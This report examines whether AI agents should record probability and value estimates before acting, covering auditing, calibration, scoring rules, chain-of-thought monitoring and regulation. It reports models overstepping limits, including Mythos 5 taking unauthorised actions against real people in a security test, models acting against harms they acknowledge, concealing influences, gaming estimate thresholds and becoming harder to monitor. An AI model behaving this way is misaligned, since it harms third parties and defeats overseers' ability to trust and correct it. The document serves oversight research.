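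The size of this improvement is uncertain because the inferred values were rough. These values correctly predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it. Random guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the second set was estimated more accurately.

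To see when choices formed, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a direction. The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated a final choice in its reasoning, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, typically about 520 tokens earlier. An estimate at the end of such reasoning would come after the decision, though it could still describe the decision accurately.

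The text did affect the model's preference, however. In another test, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second-favourite direction was correct. If the model had been giving its eventual move a probability below 70%, this changed its preference every time. If that probability was at least 95%, it did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference only about 10% of the time. An agent that writes its estimate early is therefore more likely to be influenced by it, for better or worse, than one that writes it last. All these results come from one small model on a single map, where every move had a predictable effect.

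### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

An agent can also answer a question correctly and then act against its own answer. In three of Okcu and colleagues' examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. In a more serious case in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

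In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. They took the model's notes on its work so far and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue its task.

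With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually replied that going ahead would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. But when it carried on with the task, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit prohibition to the notes stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often went ahead in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear for just three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected a test. The researchers suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to check.

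The models' reasoning during the task is the most troubling part for an expected-value requirement. When models went ahead, they mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often justified going ahead by claiming that the person was simulated, though the evidence was equally consistent with a real person. If it had stated an estimate at that point, it might have left out the harm or given it a probability close to zero. The estimate would then have agreed with the action and passed any check that only compared the two.

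### Consequences for the three forms

Under a report-only requirement, a capable model's numbers are worth recording because they usually carry information about its choices. The agent should write them in the same run as the action and before it has reasoned its way to a decision. A company can also run the sufficiency test on its own logs. It needs the stated probability, the action and the result for each fix. For fixes the agent did not apply, the result can come from the person who checked them. If the actions predict success better than the numbers do, a mismatch between the two may mean that the agent noticed something it didn't write down.

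A binding requirement would prevent the agent from using that unstated knowledge. If a failed fix wastes 200 minutes, the threshold is 95%, so the agent would have to ask about all 200 fixes it rated at 90%. Without the rule, it would apply the 100 fixes that have a 98% success rate, each of which saves an average of six minutes compared with asking. The rule therefore loses 600 minutes, even though knowing the agent's actions improved the predictions by only 7%. The rule would work better for an agent whose actions gave no information beyond its stated numbers.

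Binding an agent to its estimates would also require software that compares the totals with the action and blocks any mismatch, because Somov and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model to obey its record isn't enough. The studies that found stated probabilities informative did not use them to decide what the agent did, so their results may not hold once an agent has to adjust the number to take the action it prefers.

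The evidence on edited records favours having an external program do the calculation, provided that the agent can't act without going through it. But a program that received a near-zero probability of harm from Mythos 5 would have approved the action. It would be safer to get that probability from a separate copy of the model that isn't working on the task. In the simulation, answers obtained this way were much better than the model's behaviour, but they were often wrong until the notes contained several clear signs that the person was real. These errors are another reason to keep the agent's permissions out of the calculation.

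## What an auditor can check in the record

An auditor can find some faults in a record from the numbers alone. Other checks require a log of past incidents or thousands of results. Some faults don't show up in the numbers, so an auditor may also want to read the agent's reasoning or measure the activity inside its neural network.

### Checks on a few records

Arithmetic is the easiest thing to check. A program can confirm that the probabilities add up to one, recompute each total and compare the best option with what the agent did. Even a small slip can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent gives the fix a 99% chance of working but enters the loss from a failure as 200 minutes instead of 2,000. The expected value of applying the fix then comes out at +57.4 minutes instead of +39.4. Asking comes out at +49.4, so the agent would apply the fix even though asking is the better option.

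An auditor needs information from outside the record to find an omitted outcome. A company can count how many of last year's failures involved damage that no estimate mentioned. If 10 out of 40 did, it can add those kinds of damage to the form. It can also have a second copy of the model produce its own list, but the two copies may omit the same outcomes.

Similar cases should get similar numbers. The value an agent assigns to an hour's downtime on a given server shouldn't depend on which repair it is considering, so an auditor can compare the average value in records that end in "apply" with the average in records that end in "ask". If the agent values an hour's downtime at 2,000 minutes when it asks and 500 when it acts, it may be choosing the figure to suit the decision. Probabilities need more tolerance, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimate for one case can change each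 time it reasons through the case again. An auditor can rerun a few cases to measure this spread, then look for differences too large for it to explain.

### How many cases calibration takes

To check calibration, an auditor compares stated probabilities with results. Suppose the agent states a failure rate of p₀ and the auditor wants to know if the true rate is as high as p₁. The number of cases needed is approximately:

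n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With the two constants, the test wrongly flags an accurate agent 5% of the time and detects the higher failure rate 80% of the time.

| Stated failure rate | True failure rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 150 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 |
| 0.3% | 0.5% | 5,600 |
| 0.03% | 0.05% | 56,000 |

An agent that applied ten fixes a day, each with a stated 99.7% chance of success, would take about 18 months to produce 5,600 cases. The company may well have replaced the model by then. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If one faulty library spoils ten fixes at once, those results contain less information than ten independent ones, so the auditor needs more cases.

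Large errors in stated probabilities are much easier to detect than small ones. If fixes rated at 99.7% really work 95% of the time, about 60 cases are enough to detect the difference. Errors near the threshold do little harm. In the fix-or-ask example, applying the fix and asking are equally good at 99.5%, so an agent that states 99.7% when the truth is 99.5% loses nothing by applying the fix.

The record may not reveal an overconfident estimate when failures are rare but very harmful. Suppose a successful fix saves 10 minutes and a failed one wastes 200,000. Attempting the fix is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99.995%. If an agent states 99.999% when the true chance is 99.9%, each fix loses 190 minutes on average, yet there is a 37% chance that 1,000 fixes will pass without a failure. The company could easily discover the error only after a failure that an accurate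 estimate would have prevented.

### Bad probability, bad value or bad luck

After a failure, an auditor tries to find out which of the agent's estimates, if any, was wrong. A single failure is stronger evidence against an extreme estimate than against a moderate one. Suppose the agent rates certain fixes 99.7% likely to work, and the auditor starts with a 90% chance that this rating is accurate and a 10% chance that the fixes actually fail 5% of the time. One failure raises that 10% to 65%, because failures are much more common if the rating is wrong. If the agent had instead stated 90%, and the auditor had started with a 10% chance that the true figure was 80%, one failure would raise that 10% only to 18%.

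The estimated damage from a failure is hard to check because only failures provide data about it. If the agent's estimated failure rate of 0.3% is accurate, 5,600 fixes will produce about 17 failures. Suppose 95% of failures waste 500 minutes each and the rest waste 32,000, an average of about 2,100. There is a 42% chance that none of the 17 is a large one. In that case, the auditor would see an average of 500 minutes, and a company that adopted this figure would lower the threshold for acting from 99.5% to 98%. The auditor should therefore be slow to reduce a damage estimate just because recent failures did little damage.

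### Outcomes that nobody observes

Nobody learns what would have happened if the agent had taken an action it rejected. Suppose an agent declines 300 times to restart a server because it estimates a 5% chance of losing data. If the true chance is 0.05%, an auditor won't find the mistake in the log. Because needless caution produces no failures to count, an auditor who investigates only failures will catch overconfidence and tend to make agents more cautious, whether or not they should be.

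When the agent asks a person instead of acting, the person's check shows whether the action would have worked. In other cases, the company can try the rejected action on a copy of the system. It can also have software carry out a random one in 50 of the rejected actions, counting each result 50 times when estimating how often such actions succeed. These random trials lose a lot of time if the agent was right to hold back. Applying a fix with a 95% chance of working loses 90 minutes on average compared with asking, so 60 such trials would lose about 5,400 minutes. Random trials make sense only for actions that are easy to undo.

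A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If an agent writes that a fix has only a 60% chance of working, an engineer may examine it closely and correct a mistake. The fix then works, and the agent looks too pessimistic. An estimate of 99.9% may make failure more likely, because nobody watches for problems.

*True answers from AI*, a post on the design of safe AI systems, proposes occasionally erasing the AI's message at random before anybody reads it, and rewarding the AI for accuracy only in those cases. The AI then has no reason to pick a number for its effect on readers, since nobody reads the estimates that determine its reward. A company could copy this by hiding a random 5% of estimates from its staff and measuring calibration on those alone, although staff would then miss any warnings in the hidden estimates.

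### What reading the agent's reasoning adds

An auditor can read the agent's chain of thought as well as its record and its actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how much this helps. Monitorability is how well a reader of an agent's reasoning can predict a given property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The reader, or monitor, was usually another language model. The 13 evaluations cover 24 test environments and have three designs:

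- **Intervention:** researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it changed what the agent did.
- **Process:** only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor looks for evidence that the agent used one of them.
- **Outcome property:** the result shows what the agent did. For example, if an agent passes tests that no honest program could pass, it must have tampered with them.

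*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines the score as the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that accuses everybody scores 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if 1% of agents cheat, a monitor that never accuses anyone is 99% accurate but catches no cheating.

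Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the actions and final answers, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute. Results varied by environment, and monitors did badly at detecting when a model's moral judgments had shifted to please the user.

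OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave their responses to a monitor. The monitor improved more when it was given the new reasoning than when it was given only the new answer. An estimate written for an auditor resembles an answer, so it may leave out things the reasoning contains. A company that collects estimates should therefore keep the reasoning too.

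Critics object that many of the evaluations don't measure how well harm is detected. Intervention tests measure how openly a model mentions what affected its answer, and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. Intervention tests also can't identify which answers a hint caused. If 30% of a model's answers are B without a hint and 60% are B with one, the hint accounts for half of the B answers in the second case, but nobody knows which half. A monitor can get a perfect score by flagging the right number of answers, even if it flags the wrong ones.

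Tests that depend on the outcome are also difficult to design, because the designers have to be sure what the outcome means. Some of the "impossible" coding tasks require an extremely short program, but critics found that a model could solve one of them honestly in 93 characters, within the limit of 96. A monitor that correctly reported no cheating in that case would be scored as wrong.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected a selection error that had made monitorability seem to fall late in one training run on a test of deliberate underperformance. By then, much of the data came from questions where the model only appeared to be underperforming, by chance. The paper's remedy is to split each question's samples at random, use one part to decide whether the question belongs in the test, and measure the result on the other part. Auditors of expected-value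 records need the same precaution. If they search a log for the type of repair with the worst results, they will partly be selecting for bad luck, so they should measure that type's failure rate on new cases.

The evaluations did not find that reinforcement learning made models much harder to monitor at the scale of late 2025. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and called for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability fell at most output lengths, even when the monitor saw everything. OpenAI also warns that models of this class could evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

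Part of the reason may be that such models need to write less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI measured the length of mathematics problem that a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes and Astra reached 30.9, though AISI says Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. An expected-value calculation with two options and two outcomes takes a person a minute or two. A model with this ability could plausibly do the calculation without writing it down, so the estimate it writes might not be the one that determined its action.

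### Steps that look important

Reading the reasoning is useful only if the reader can tell which parts affected the decision. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for small models solving mathematics problems. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of a step is the change in that share when the model includes it:

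importance = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two sentences look equally important on the page, but the first had no effect on the result, while the second, about the position of a particular point, raised the chance of the model's eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. Only about 2% of all steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

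Other language models were poor at finding those steps from the text. The best one without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training on examples helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only slightly with correct ones. An auditor may therefore learn something from the reasoning behind a failed fix, but should be cautious about explaining why a successful one worked.

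Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, reported a more encouraging figure for a different question. They had models follow chains of made-up facts and state each intermediate result. While a model was stating a result, the researchers replaced its internal activity with activity from a run in which that result was different. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed to the one implied by the replacement 77% of the time. Editing the written text, as Somov and colleagues did, changed the answer 88% of the time on the same problems. Text edits may therefore overstate how much a model normally relies on what it has written. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 68% on chains of two facts and 30% on chains of six.

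The 2% and the 77% are compatible. An answer can depend on information in a step even if the step has no importance by Du and colleagues' measure, which is low when the model would have written much the same thing on any attempt. If an agent always rates a particular repair at 95%, restarting it just before it writes the estimate changes nothing, but replacing the 95% with 99.9% might change a lot. To find out whether an estimate mattered, an auditor should test a different number as well as rerun the agent. Both studies used small models and artificial or mathematical tasks, so neither percentage will apply to a repair agent.

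### Influences that the text never mentions

Something can also affect a decision without appearing in the record. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint:

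| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An auditor who saw only the answers would have found a sign of the hint in about a third of the cases. Access to the reasoning would have raised this to 88%. Models were fairly open about following a professor but much less open about using improperly obtained information. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

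These figures are rough because a search for words such as "source" or "pattern" will match some uses unrelated to the hint and miss acknowledgments worded differently. Some models may also have reached the same wrong answer without the hint. The results are still a reason for caution about estimates. If a manager's message that a fix is urgent pushes an agent's figure from 98% to 99.7%, the record will probably contain only the 99.7%.

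### How people respond to the numbers

Reviewers' trust in an AI can change with the confidence it states. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants worked with an AI's predictions, and some also saw a confidence figure for each one. Seeing the figure raised their trust when it was above 80% and seemed to lower it when it was below 60%. Participants who didn't see it trusted the AI about equally in every case. This response is useful if the figures are accurate. It would lead reviewers to trust an agent too much if the agent were like the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested, which estimated a 73% or 77% chance of success on work that usually failed.

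Figures that are too low also do harm. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that when an AI understated its confidence, people ignored its good advice more often and gained less accuracy from working with it.

Evidence is mixed on whether people trust precise numbers more than they should. *Missing Pieces* (2024) gave gig drivers a tool that estimated their earnings and varied how the tool presented uncertainty. The researchers predicted that more detailed estimates would increase the drivers' trust and reliance, and that ranges would reduce them, but neither prediction held consistently. A company can't assume that replacing "99.7%" with "99% to 99.8%" will make its reviewers more careful, so it should test the format on them.

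Reviewers also behave differently when they have to answer for their own judgments. In a 1999 review of the research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that it encourages careful, self-critical thought under rather narrow conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will need to explain how they reached it. The audience has to be well informed and interested in accuracy, and people must not know its views. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves to an opinion tend to look for justifications.

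In a ten-month forecasting tournament that Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew with time. Those held accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. The accuracy result complicates early research, which favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their results, since a good decision can turn out badly.

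For expected-value records, this suggests having reviewers write their own estimate before they see the agent's, explain it, and later learn how it compared with the result. This feedback would be of little use for events as rare as a failure with a 0.3% chance, so for those a company has to rely on the quality of the reviewers' explanations.

### Grading the estimates

If developers train agents to write better estimates, the result depends on how the estimates are graded. Suppose a reviewer approves any record that gives a fix at least a 99.5% chance, and the agent earns a reward for each approval. Training will make the agent more likely to write 99.6%, whatever the true chance. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever was approved. Guan and colleagues tested a related danger by directly rewarding or penalising the content of a model's reasoning,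 and their evaluations detected the resulting loss of monitorability. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning.

Grading estimates against results is safer, provided the scoring rule is proper, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. A penalty equal to the distance between the estimate and the result is not proper. An agent that believes an outcome is 80% likely expects a penalty of 0.32 for stating 80% but only 0.20 for stating 100%, so it learns to exaggerate. The Brier score, which squares the distance, is proper and removes this incentive.

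Proper scores can differ in how heavily they penalise errors in extreme estimates. The Brier score barely penalises stating 99.7% when the truth is 95%. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It penalises the same error slightly more than stating 50% when the truth is 70%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for an agent whose decisions depend on a 99.5% threshold.

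A new problem arises when the agent also picks the action. It can then improve its score by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. *True answers from AI* and the discussion below it work through this with two scores. Let u be the value of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q the agent's stated expectation of it:

squared-error score = −(q − u)²

alternative score = 2qu − q²

The two differ only by u². An agent that merely predicts can't affect u², so both scores make it state its true expectation. An agent that acts can affect it. Suppose it can choose a safe action worth 0.4 for certain or a better one with a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth nothing:

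| Action | Average value | Squared-error score | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Better | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

Under the squared-error score, the agent takes the worse action because it can predict that action's result perfectly. Under the alternative, its expected score is the square of the chosen action's average value, so it takes the better action and still reports honestly.

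The alternative also has a flaw, because it rewards knowledge that has no practical use. An agent facing a result that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 expects a score of 0.25. If it first runs a test that reveals the result without changing it, the expected score doubles to 0.5, so it would run tests just to be certain. A commenter on the post thought the more interesting question was how to build an agent that both picks the best action and honestly reports what it expects, and the scoring formula doesn't fully answer that.

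A binding requirement gives the agent more reason to inflate its estimate, because it may act only if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose the true chance is 99% and the agent states 99.6% to get above the threshold. This adds 0.000036 to its expected Brier penalty, so even a tiny reward for finishing the task would outweigh it. With a logarithmic score, the added penalty is about 0.003, which is larger but still small. It is safest to get the estimate from a separate model that is rewarded only for accuracy.

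### Reading the network directly

Researchers can also look for an agent's beliefs in its activations, as Okcu and colleagues did with an agent in a grid. Interest in this method has grown as written reasoning has become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that should produce results sooner. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

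*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns activations into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

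A tool like this could help an auditor find omitted outcomes. If the description of an agent's activity mentions damage to the backups and the record doesn't, the auditor can ask about it. But the training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and these may not be true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different tool that reads the concepts a model is using partway through its calculation. Their improved version finds intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary.

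None of these tools yet gives an auditor figures such as the agent's real estimate of the chance that a fix will fail. A developer could train a classifier to predict failure from the activations and compare its predictions with the written figure. If the classifier predicted results better, the agent would have information that it wasn't reporting. But calibrating the classifier against results near a threshold of 99.5% would take thousands of cases too. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. Lindsey argues that improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is more urgent because written reasoning may become less informative.

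## Existing and proposed rules, and when a requirement pays

Some laws and official guidelines already call for companies to log what their AI systems do, put people in charge of them, and estimate their risks, though for a whole system or type of task rather than for each action. A rule requiring agents to state expected values would go further. Whether it is worth having depends on what the records cost and how many losses they prevent.

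### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act covers agents under its general rules and has no separate category for them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls the safety of a regulated product. An agent that repairs a company's internal software would usually not be high-risk.

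Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so people can spot risky situations and monitor how the system is working. It specifies what to record, such as the time of each use and who verified a match, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Under Article 26, companies that deploy high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent that applied ten fixes a day would produce about 1,800 records in that time, roughly a third of the 5,600 an auditor needs to tell a 0.3% failure rate from 0.5%.

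*Article 14* covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override that output and stop the system, and they must stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. None of these three articles mentions the probability or value of an action's outcomes.

The Act does use both ideas for the system as a whole. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate its risks and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, a provider could test whether an agent's fixes succeed 99% of the time, without the agent stating the chance that a particular fix will succeed. Under a separate code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, according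 to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations judge the likelihood and impact of harm for each use they plan. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted data. Impact depends on factors such as whether the agent can change data and whether anyone can undo the change. The framework gives no formula for combining these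 factors.

One of its case studies comes closer to a stated estimate. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act once the user confirms |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
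| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

For requests in the first group, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer regularly checks a sample. The company decided in advance whether the agent may act on each type of request, so its permission doesn't depend on the score. The agent never puts a value on the possible outcomes.

The main US risk framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It also describes risk by an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, with the stated aims of making them secure, identifiable and able to work with other systems. Those aims, the EU articles and Singapore's risk assessment would not require an agent to state probabilities and values before it acts.

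### Proposals that come closer

In December 2023, OpenAI published a paper with early recommendations for agents. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk on the paper, Shavit (2024) imagines a user who asks an assistant for a California roll and gets a non-refundable $2,000 plane ticket from California to Japan. Three of the paper's seven practices could have helped: an agent should by default reflect on its uncertainty and ask for clarification, show its reasoning to the user, and get approval for high-risk actions.

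These practices serve much of the purpose of an expected-value estimate without the numbers. In the plane ticket example, numbers would add little, since even a 1% chance of a misunderstanding means an average loss of $20, which far outweighs the inconvenience of a quick question. Shavit also warns that people who have to approve too many actions start to approve them without looking.

Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes blocking a consequential action until someone has settled the premises that justify it. Each premise is marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected, and it becomes committed only when the evidence for it meets a standard that a human expert has set. Software outside the model allows the action only if every premise it depends on is committed, or if the expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk.

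In Jain's example, a physics teacher wants a student to understand Newton's third law. The student scores 85% on practice questions, above the teacher's 80% target, but can't explain the law or apply it to swimming. The decision to move on depends on the premise that a high practice score shows understanding. The software would mark this premise as contested and suggest a short test, such as having the student explain the law to the teacher. To limit interruptions, the assistant raises a question only if the answer could change the decision and is worth the time it takes.

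For the software fix, the premises might be that last night's backup is complete and that no customer is using the server. A reviewer can check such claims more easily than a probability of 99.7%. But checking them one at a time can hide the total risk. If an action depends on five independent premises, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 95%. Every premise could meet a 99% standard, so the agent would apply the fix, even though it should ask when the overall chance is 95%. So a premise gate still needs an overall estimate when an action depends on many uncertain claims. Jain's paper sets out predictions but reports no experiments.

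A developer could also require an agent to prove its claims where practical. If a test can show that a file is valid, for example, the agent has to run the test. It may give a probability only where no practical proof exists, and if it has no basis for a probability either, it says that it doesn't know. This would stop an agent from writing "99% likely to be valid" when it could check.

Such a rule needs a penalty for bluffing. An honest proof pays for the agent when:

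αP > Δ + C

Here α is the chance of an audit, P is the penalty if the audit exposes a bluff, Δ is what the agent gains from a successful bluff, and C is what it would lose by producing the proof. If the agent would gain two points from a bluff and lose three by producing a proof, and auditors check 5% of claims, the penalty has to be more than 100 points. The scheme works best in mathematics and programming, where proofs are often easy to produce. An agent can rarely prove that a fix will work on a live server, so it would usually give a probability instead, and someone would still have to supply the values of the outcomes.

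### Selective records and cultivated judgment

More information can make oversight worse. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five AI agents working together to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and an auditor reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to get through the 7,230-word log.

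Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few signs that would let them notice a failure in time to act. The right signs depend on the task and the reader. An expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed records of each action, while a beginner may need alerts and a short summary. They also consider an agent's explanation of its own actions a poor substitute for records that builders design for auditing.

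Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory includes an example of a useful sign. An agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, the researcher can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong.

A short record can also leave out the agent's mistake. In another task, the agent had to calculate each fly's average speed and then the average for the group. It used a single fly for the whole group, and its answer happened to be close enough to pass. An expected-value record could contain an accurate probability that the agent reached by a bad method. Passi and Singh's argument supports a brief record that links each important figure to its evidence, such as the test result behind a figure of 99.7%.

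Anthropic's constitution for Claude favours judgment over strict rules in most cases, partly because of how training generalises. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Compulsory estimates carry a similar risk, because an agent that has to fill in figures it can't support might learn to put completing the form ahead of accuracy.

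Under the constitution, Claude is still supposed to consider much of what an expected-value estimate contains. When a request might cause harm, Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be and how many people it would affect, but without writing down numbers or adding them up. A few actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, are absolutely prohibited and not subject to this weighing. On long tasks, Claude should avoid stopping unnecessarily, but according to the constitution, a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

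The constitution and an expected-value requirement therefore differ mainly on whether the weighing should be explicit. A company could combine them by letting the model use its judgment in most of its work and requiring a record for a few types of action.

### What happened when governments had to calculate

US federal agencies have faced a similar requirement since 1981. Before issuing a major regulation, generally one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, they must estimate its costs and benefits, and a White House office reviews the analysis.

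The requirement that U.S. agencies weigh costs and benefits was nearly binding at first. President Reagan's 1981 order told agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs, as far as the law allowed. President Clinton's 1993 replacement required that the benefits "justify" the costs and told agencies to consider effects that are hard to measure. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, but the agency has still published cost estimates for such standards, in effect for information only.

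In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared agencies' forecasts with later results for 28 regulations. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for only three. Their estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were less biased. The totals were often too high because agencies misjudged how much a regulation would achieve, which suggests they may have overestimated the benefits too.

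If the estimates of costs and benefits are both too high, the comparison between them can still be roughly right. Harrington later checked the forecast ratio of benefits to costs for 61 regulations. It was about right for 16, and the rest were split fairly evenly between too high and too low. Individual estimates were often wrong, but they did not consistently favour regulating. Both studies covered only regulations for which later data existed, which may not be typical, and nobody can observe the results of a regulation that an agency abandoned.

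Agencies also often left out the most important figure, net benefits (benefits minus costs). Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley examined 74 EPA analyses from three presidencies and found that about 70% didn't include it. Software can stop an AI agent from submitting an incomplete form, but the figures the agent enters may still be meaningless.

In 1997 the Congressional Budget Office reported that 85 of the analyses had cost an average of about $570,000. If a regulation could waste $100 million, an analysis at that price is worth paying for when it has more than a 0.57% chance of preventing the mistake. These studies don't measure that chance, because they can't show what the agencies would have decided without the analysis.

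### A rule for when a requirement pays

The same reasoning works for AI agents. Let L be the size of the loss that a record might prevent, and q the chance that it does so for a given action. On average, the requirement then saves qL per action. It also costs c to write and read the record, and d in worse decisions, such as needless questions. The requirement is worth having when:

qL > c + d, or q > (c + d) / L

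In the fix-or-ask example, a bad fix wastes 2,000 minutes. If writing and reading the record takes three minutes and worse decisions waste one more, q must be above 4 / 2,000, or 0.2%, so the record has to prevent more than one bad fix in every 500 actions to save time. If the reviewer has to read half an hour of logs instead, the threshold rises to about 1.6%.

A company can estimate q by multiplying how often the agent would make the serious mistake without a record by the share of those mistakes the record would prevent. Suppose 5% of the fixes the agent would apply are bad, and the record stops one in ten of them. Then q is 0.5%, and the requirement saves an average of 10 minutes per fix and takes four, for a net gain of six. If only 1% of fixes are bad, q is 0.1% and the requirement loses two minutes per fix.

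Passing this test shows only that a written estimate is better than nothing. When 5% of fixes are bad, asking a person every time gains 90 minutes per fix, compared with six for the estimate. If the company already asks a person every time, a written estimate can prevent very few further losses. It might still be worth requiring if it shows which questions are unnecessary.

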